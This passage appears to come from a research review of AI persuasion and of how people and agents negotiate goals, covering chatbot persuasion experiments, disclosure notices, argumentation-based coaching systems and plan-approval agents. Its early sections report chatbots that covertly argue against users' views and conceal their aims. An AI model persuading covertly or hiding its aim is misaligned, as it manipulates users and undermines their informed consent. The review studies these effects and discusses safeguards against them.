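Researchers paid the people in these studies to discuss one subject at length. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

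The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. Tadepalli (2026) also argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that study results have not carried over to the real world.

That reassurance may not apply to an agent that proposes goals. The covert chatbot had to wait for its user to mention the policy, whereas an assistant that suggests cycling to work or a drone that asks to inspect a building raises the subject itself and expects an answer. Their conversations are more like the single open conversation than the eight weeks of hints. Secrecy probably doesn't explain why the covert chatbot persuaded people so little, since in another experiment a chatbot was twice as persuasive when people didn't know its aim.

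### Telling people what the agent wants

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of disclosure. In the experiment, 1,500 UK adults talked to the same persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies, and the on-screen notice varied between participants.

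| Notice | Shift in attitude (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| A prominent label identifying the AI | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because at least 98% of each group, including the one without a label, already knew that they had talked to an AI. Labels on written messages also made no difference to persuasion in a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*. A label might even help the persuader. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view when they believed it came from an AI.

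The longer notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its aim. We can't tell which part of the notice made people resist, and a company could write a misleading one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Auditing them is more practical than auditing an assertion attitude, because an inspector can read an instruction but would have to infer what an agent privately believes.

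A general warning may be enough to make people harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in attitudes by 48% (95% CI: 37% to 59%). Adding which way the model would argue made no detectable difference. Participants' trust in AI in general didn't fall significantly.

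Halving the effect of persuasion helps only if people discount the bad arguments. An operator who has read such a warning might question the drone's remark about its spare battery, but she might equally dismiss a true report of a fire. Neither experiment measured whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones, and Orchinik and Rand identify this as a question for later work.

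### Other ways to protect the listener

Limits on personalisation would apparently achieve little, at least for political opinions. Information about the listener added only 0.43 points in the 2025 experiments, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) found no evidence that tailored messages work much better than a generic one. The models in the 2025 experiments were given a person's starting opinion, her reasons for it and facts such as her age and party. A personal assistant with years of her messages and calendar entries would have far more information, and might be able to pick which of her commitments to remind her of.

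A cap on speed and length has stronger support, although Hackenburg and colleagues introduced theirs to explain the models' advantage, not as a safeguard. Their cap reduced the models' effect by 4.2 points, or roughly 30%. Unlike most protections in the formal literature, a cap is also a rule that a protocol can state and a listener can check, because she can see how long a message is. It would limit what she learns whenever the agent has a lot of useful information to give.

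Researchers in both large studies checked the models' accuracy afterwards, so we can't tell from the results whether live checking would protect a listener. It would presumably help against invented claims, but not against true claims chosen selectively, such as the claim that the drone had a spare battery in the van.

An opposing advocate could supply the missing test record. AI safety researchers have proposed a version of this called debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or another model. None of the persuasion experiments described here included an opponent, but their results suggest difficulties that a debate would have to handle. A second model could challenge doubtful claims as fast as the first one makes them, which a person can't do. But if people respond to the number of claims, the side that makes more of them may win, and the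 judge has twice as much to read. Debates about goals are also harder to settle than debates about facts, such as whether a battery works, because a choice like whether to cycle or swim depends partly on what the judge wants.

Nobody in these studies had to wait before deciding, so they don't test delay directly, but the follow-ups suggest that it would matter. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, and in the 2026 study about 14% of the models' effect remained after five to ten months. Someone deciding how to get fit could easily wait a day, but a drone operator with two minutes of spare battery can't. People who wait long enough may also forget the good arguments they heard, not just the bad ones.

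### From an opinion to an adopted goal

In most of these experiments, participants finished by rating a policy. They could move a slider by 13 points without having to act on it afterwards, which falls well short of adopting a goal. The donations come closer because people gave up real money, but they involved a single decision about a £1 bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the effects of AI persuasion on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. We therefore can't use a shift in opinion to estimate the probability that someone will adopt an agent's goal.

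The cycling study proposed a personal goal to people who might have adopted it. It measured whether they believed they should cycle to work, but not whether they then did so. In the treasure hunt with Fiona, people acted on a plan they had discussed with a robot, but the game had set the overall goal.

Consent also requires more than compliance. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change in people who have no choice about hearing the message, but not whether they consider the practice legitimate. The disclosure experiment gives some reason to think they might not. People who had seen the chatbot's instructions rated the conversation as more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it, though the conversation still moved their opinions by 6 points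 on average.

None of these experiments measures consent to an agent's goal. To measure it, researchers would have to let participants refuse the goal or propose another, and check weeks later whether they were still pursuing what they had agreed to. Researchers would also have to show participants what the agent had left out and ask whether they would agree again.

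## Systems built for actual users

People have used few of the formal models outside experiments, and fewer still let people negotiate a goal. Xydis and colleagues tried to include every relevant application of argumentation-based dialogue, and sorted 19 papers by type of dialogue, counting some under more than one type.

| Type of dialogue | Papers |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | 11 |
| Inquiry | 7 |
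| Information-seeking | 4 |
| Deliberation | 3 |
| Negotiation | 2 |

At least eight of the 19 papers describe programs that researchers tested with people. Seven of those eight describe programs designed to persuade, including the tuition-fee program and the robot Fiona. Most of the other papers rely on formal proofs.

One of the two papers on negotiation describes software agents that negotiate with each other. The other describes a program that tries to get an Estonian speaker to agree to do something. The user picks replies from a menu, and the program keeps a model of the user and can entice, persuade or threaten. It can use each argument only once and stops when it has none left. When volunteers tried it, 65% of the conversations ended without the user agreeing. The program argues for the same action throughout, so the user can refuse it, but the two don't negotiate an alternative.

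A stress-management assistant comes closer to a negotiation over goals. It recommends a relaxing activity, which the user can add to her schedule or argue against. But the assistant is only an example scenario for a software library, and the review lists formal proofs as the library's only evaluation.

The Dutch police have put an argumentation system on their public website, where people can report online trade fraud. The complainant describes what happened in her own words, and the program extracts the facts and combines them with rules about fraud. It keeps asking questions until no further answer could change its conclusion. The system is two-way because her answers feed into its arguments, but the only question open to argument is whether she was defrauded, not what she or the police should try to achieve.

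### A dialogue game for setting health goals

The closest match to a person and an agent negotiating a goal comes from health coaching. *A dialogue game for multi-party goal-setting in health coaching* (Snaith, De Franco et al., 2018) presents a game in which a patient and several virtual coaches look for a goal they can all accept. The game is based on simulated consultations between health professionals and actors playing patients.

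In one of these, a coach has suggested that Kate, who is on a low-carb diet, eat more carbohydrates to steady her blood sugar. She asks whether this is an attempt to get her to eat carbs. A diet coach then suggests changing the type of carbohydrate instead, and lists wholemeal bread, pasta, rice, beans and pulses. Kate says she would try beans and pulses. Snaith and colleagues consider it important that she picked the goal herself, because people need to feel that a goal is their own before they will pursue it.

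In the formal game, the coach with the most relevant expertise becomes the lead coach and proposes a goal. Any coach can justify, revise or challenge a goal, or accept one from the patient. The patient can accept a goal, say she is unsure, or revise it. The patient has her own commitment store, and the coaches share another. They have agreed on a goal once it is in both stores.

The user who preferred swimming to cycling could reach her goal as follows.

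| Move | Added to the coaches' store | Added to the user's store |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The lead coach proposes cycling to work | Cycling | – |
| 2. The user says she is unsure | – | – |
| 3. The lead coach justifies cycling: it would make her fitter | The reason, and its link to cycling | – |
| 4. The user revises the goal to swimming | – | Swimming |
| 5. A coach accepts swimming | Swimming | – |

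The user can therefore change the goal, which few systems in this field allow. But she can't suggest swimming at move 2, because the rules let her answer a new proposal only by accepting it or saying she is unsure. She has to wait until a coach has justified cycling. At move 5, a coach could revise her goal again instead of accepting it.

She also can't tell the coaches that the road is dangerous. Only coaches have a locution for giving reasons, so she has to say "unsure" whatever her objection is. Kate's question about what her coach was up to would also become "unsure". The coaches would then have to guess what was wrong, as management's agent did in the labour dispute over pensions.

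The patient also cannot reject a goal outright, although she can end the conversation at any time. Snaith and colleagues planned to let her reject goals, after which the coaches would find out her reasons and, if appropriate, try to persuade her to reconsider.

The game does let a coach take the patient's side, a protection that most two-party protocols lack. In another of the simulated consultations, a diet coach implies that Linda should give up her two daily chocolate bars, and a general practitioner objects that this seems harsh, although Linda hadn't complained. Under the formal rules, however, a coach can challenge the first proposal only after the patient has said she is unsure. If she accepts at once, the dialogue ends. Snaith and colleagues reason that coaches who know less about the subject shouldn't question a goal that the patient and the lead coach both accept. But this rule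 doesn't protect patients who agree too readily, and they most need an ally.

### The Council of Coaches

Snaith and colleagues wrote the game for Council of Coaches, a European research project that built a group of animated health coaches. *A demonstration of multi-party dialogue using virtual coaches* (Snaith, Op Den Akker and colleagues, 2018) describes the project's first prototype, which ran the game alongside a protocol for introductory chats.

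*Agents United* (Beinema, Davison and colleagues, 2021) describes the later software, which ran conversations in two ways. Introductions and small talk followed scripts, while conversations about setting an activity goal used dialogue games and argumentation. In these, one program listed the types of move that the rules allowed, such as proposing a goal. Another worked out the content, such as a target of 10,000 steps, from what the system knew about the user, and looked up a sentence to express it. The user then chose a reply from a menu. The sentences came in different styles, such as friendly or authoritative, so two users could hear the same proposal put with very different force.

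Hurmuz, Jansen-Kosterink and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a virtual coaching system eHealth intervention*, gave Council of Coaches to 51 people in the Netherlands aged 55 or over to use at home. Together, the coaches had 160 dialogues. Forty-eight participants used the system at least once. They used it on an average of 5.3 days in four weeks, and 21 of them used it during an optional second month.

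| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Usability (out of 100) | 51.4 |
| Trust in the technology (1 to 7) | 4.6 |
| Intention to use it (1 to 7) | 2.9 |
| Would recommend it to others | 12 people |
| Would not recommend it | 30 people |

Most people who commented on ease of use said the system was easy to use. The main objection was that the coaches' information was too general, which 15 people gave as a reason for not recommending the system. One person said the questions came from situations unlike their own. Others found the conversations childish or patronising, or complained that they couldn't ask questions. Daily step counts rose, but not significantly, and there was no control group.

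These results don't establish whether the goal-setting game works. The paper doesn't identify which software ran the 160 dialogues, or report how often participants revised their goals or whether they stuck to them. It is encouraging that participants' favourite coach was Olivia, the physical activity coach, and that one reason they gave was that her goals were realistic, though she also had the most dialogue.

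The project's designers had another reason for letting coaches argue with each other. According to Hurmuz and colleagues, one of the core ideas behind the council was that watching two coaches discuss a health topic may convince a person more easily than hearing from one coach directly. So the feature that lets a coach defend the patient can also be used to persuade her. Snaith and colleagues even proposed that the coaches could agree on a joint strategy before the patient joins, in which case the coach who seems to be on her side might be following the same plan as the coach he is challenging.

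*Multi-Perspective Persuasion by a Council of Virtual Coaches* (2020) tested such discussions about losing weight. In each of two sessions, 38 people, mostly students, heard six tips from three coaches. In one session the coaches also argued for 20 to 30 seconds between tips. Participants' ratings of the coaches didn't differ significantly between the sessions. Interviews suggested a small increase in commitment to the advice after the coaches had argued, but 15 people felt limited in how they could respond, which was by choosing from a few buttons.

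### Systems for patients, analysts and doctors

CONSULT is a decision-support system that helps people manage chronic conditions, particularly the effects of a stroke. Kökciyan, Chapman and colleagues describe patients using it with their carers and health professionals. It collects readings from wearable sensors, health records, clinical guidelines and the patient's preferences, and turns them into arguments. A program then applies Dung's rules to decide which recommendations are acceptable. A chatbot called EQRbot presents the result and answers follow-up questions. Xydis and colleagues, several of whom worked on CONSULT, note that the chatbot doesn't yet support every move in its protocol.

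A patient can therefore influence the recommendations through her data and preferences, and can ask for reasons. Whether she can dispute the goal is less clear. Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots*, give a template for medical arguments from related work:

- The patient has certain medical facts.
- The aim is to realise goal G.
- Treatment T promotes goal G.
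- Therefore, treatment T should be considered.

The template has four critical questions: whether the treatment has failed this patient before, whether it has caused her side effects, whether anything in her medical facts rules it out, and whether something else would achieve the same goal. None of them covers whether the patient wants G. A patient who would accept slightly higher blood pressure in exchange for fewer pills could raise the side effects, but the template has no question that addresses this preference.

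The researchers tested CONSULT in a pilot study, and users' feedback indicated that it could run effectively over an extended period. The Health Research Authority's *CONSULT User study version 1.0* describes a study, scheduled to last about five months, of what makes stroke survivors accept the system and engage with it. People can, however, accept a system without ever changing one of its recommendations. The same approach led to a prototype for patients with diabetic foot ulcers, and *Assessing the POSTURE Prototype* (2018) reports the patients' views.

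CISpaces gives its users much more control over the arguments. Alice Toniolo, Timothy Norman and their colleagues built it to help intelligence analysts work out what explains a set of reports. Analysts put information into a shared diagram and mark what supports or counts against what. The program suggests critical questions about their reasoning and uses methods based on Dung's to identify the hypotheses that can be defended against counterarguments. The analysts can change any part of the diagram, but it represents what may have happened, not goals.

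*An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) presents a dialogue game for medical experts, who may be people or programs. In its example, a psychologist suggests that a patient with fatigue, weight gain and dry skin is depressed. An endocrinologist thinks an underactive thyroid is more likely because of the dry skin and a family history of autoimmune disease. They and a general practitioner agree on blood tests. When the other two want to finish, the psychologist refuses until they have discussed one more test. The endocrinologist argues that it is unnecessary, and the psychologist then agrees to finish.

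The game separates three requests that earlier systems often combine:

- *Explain* is for a participant who accepts a statement but doesn't understand why it is true.
- *Justify* is for one who doesn't accept it.
- *Clarify* is for one who doesn't understand a term.

This would be an improvement on "unsure" in the coaching game, because the coaches would know whether the patient was confused or disagreed. Shaheen and colleagues built a web version, and what they describe as a formative user study confirmed that the game met the experts' needs for collaboration. The experts can argue about the diagnosis and the tests, but the purpose of finding the best recommendation stays fixed. The patient takes no part in the discussion, although the system could use a record of it to explain the recommendation to her afterwards.

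| System | Intended users | What they can argue about | Can they change the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-setting game | Patients with virtual coaches | Which health goal to adopt | Yes, but without giving a reason |
| CONSULT | Stroke patients, carers and clinicians | Patients can question recommendations | Only indirectly, through stated preferences |
| CISpaces | Intelligence analysts | What explains the evidence | No, goals are not its subject |
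| Experts' game | Medical experts | Diagnoses and tests | No, but they can change the recommendation |

### Agents built on language models

Castagna and colleagues concede that ChatGPT and similar systems outperform chatbots based on formal argumentation. A language model can respond to an objection that nobody wrote down in advance. For example, a user can say that the road is dangerous and get a relevant answer.

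*Substance over Style* (2025) tested this kind of conversation in health coaching. The researchers built five language-model coaches with different styles. Some gave directions, some asked questions, and some helped users work things out for themselves. Thirty-one people held 155 conversations with them on topics of their own choosing. Users cared most about whether a coach was useful, and disliked a coaching style with little substance behind it. Health experts and a language model also judged the conversations, and their judgments often didn't match the users'. Testing goal negotiation by having a model grade the transcripts is therefore risky, because an outside judge may rate a goal as good when the user doesn't think it is.

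The styles differ in who makes most of the proposals, but they don't set rules for the dialogue as a protocol would. A coach that usually asks questions doesn't have to answer any, and there is no distinction between what the user has agreed to and what she has only discussed.

Some agents have explicit rules about plans. Microsoft's Magentic-UI, a 2025 research prototype that carries out tasks on the web, drafts a list of steps before it starts. The user can edit, add or delete steps, or type comments to get a new draft. The agent begins once the user accepts the plan, and it also asks for approval before sensitive actions. Google's Gemini Deep Research similarly shows the user a research plan to change or approve.

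Unlike many of the formal systems, this arrangement lets users rewrite the proposal directly, without waiting for a justification or winning an argument first. The approved plan works like a small commitment store because it records what both sides have settled on, but it contains only the steps. If a user deletes a step because it would cost too much, the plan doesn't record her reason, and the agent may propose something equally expensive later. No rule requires the agent to defend or withdraw a step when she objects. It may well give a good answer, but the designers have left that to the model.

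These agents usually start from a task the user has set, but proactive agents make suggestions without being asked. OpenAI's ChatGPT Pulse, released in 2025, does research overnight and presents ideas the next morning, which can include next steps towards a goal such as training for a triathlon. Users can steer what it proposes by rating suggestions and asking for different ones in free text. This feedback has no explicit argument structure, and a thumbs-down is even less informative than "unsure".

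### Putting arguments back into language models

Argumentative large language models, which Gabriel Freedman and colleagues introduced in 2024, are meant to combine fluent language with a formal structure. The language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. A separate formula then uses these strengths to calculate how well supported the claim is.

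Let *b* be the claim's initial strength, *s* the combined strength of its supporters and *a* that of its attackers. One such formula is:

If s ≥ a: strength = b + (1 − b)(s − a)
If s < a: strength = b − b(a − s)

Suppose the drone's claim that it should inspect the building starts at 0.5. The model rates the argument from the heat at 0.8 and the objection that the building may be a bakery at 0.4. The claim's strength is then 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.7, and a program that accepts anything above 0.5 would recommend the inspection. The operator knows the building is a bakery, so she raises the objection's rating to 0.9. The claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.45, and the program no longer recommends the inspection.

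Because the formula produces the decision, the operator can see exactly how her correction affected it, and the program can't disregard the correction. In an ordinary chat, the model might agree that the building is a bakery and still recommend the inspection. Freedman and colleagues tested the method on true-or-false claims and found it about as accurate as other ways of using the same models.

Goals are harder to handle because the formula treats "we should inspect the building" as one more claim to accept or reject. It can't represent the caretaker as a different way to keep people safe. The language model also determines which arguments appear. If it leaves out the failed test of the spare battery, the operator will lose her map even though the calculation is correct. The method lets people correct how arguments are weighed, but it doesn't provide a dialogue in which two parties develop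 a new goal.

### Why so few systems reached users

One explanation is that it takes much work to put knowledge into a form that a program can use to argue. Hadoux and colleagues needed 146 arguments and several surveys for a single debate about tuition fees. Hurmuz and colleagues report that writing the coaches' dialogues took a lot of time, yet users who explored them all on the first day found little new in the following weeks. A person's reasons for wanting to swim or cycle also depend on things like her knees, her commute and her friends, which no team can fully write down beforehand.

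Menus were partly a response to this problem, since a program can prepare for every reply if it also supplies the replies. Users complained about menus more directly than about any other feature, but some of the rigidity was deliberate. Beinema (2021), in *Tailoring coaching conversations with virtual health coaches*, describes tools that let health experts without technical training write and test dialogues, so that the advice would be safe and follow coaching guidelines. An expert can check all 160 dialogues before a patient sees them, which would be impossible with everything a language model might say.

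Free text is also hard to interpret because people leave out parts of their arguments. Xydis and colleagues give an example in which Bob tells Alice that she can't afford a restaurant because she owes money. Alice replies that she has made a deal with her creditors. Bob can't see the relevance, and only several turns later do they discover that she meant her bills, while he meant the money she owes Kate. A program would have to detect that it might have inferred the wrong missing premise. One of the persuasion chatbots in the review accepts free text and matches it to the nearest argument on file. If no argument is close enough, it gives a standard reply about whatever seems to concern the user, so an original objection gets a less relevant answer.

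Language models have greatly reduced all three problems. They come with broad knowledge, don't need menus, and are usually good at filling in a missing premise. The newer agents described here mostly use free text and approval, even though a language model could translate between ordinary speech and the formal moves of the old protocols. This suggests that there may have been other obstacles to using those protocols.

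The aims of the research probably explain some of this. The University of Twente's *24/7 support and assistance from friends of Siri and Alexa* describes Council of Coaches as a project meant to lay the groundwork for a product rather than to bring one to market. Many of the other projects aimed to show that a theory could be implemented on a computer, which required only a proof or a prototype.

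Companies may also see little reason to add a protocol when an approval button already prevents the most obvious mistakes. Requiring an agent to answer each objection or withdraw its proposal would make conversations longer, and a record of unanswered objections would mainly help the user. None of the studies here tests this explanation, but a simple experiment could test it by giving two groups the same language model, requiring the model to follow the rule with only one group, and comparing how many people in each group still want their goals a month later.
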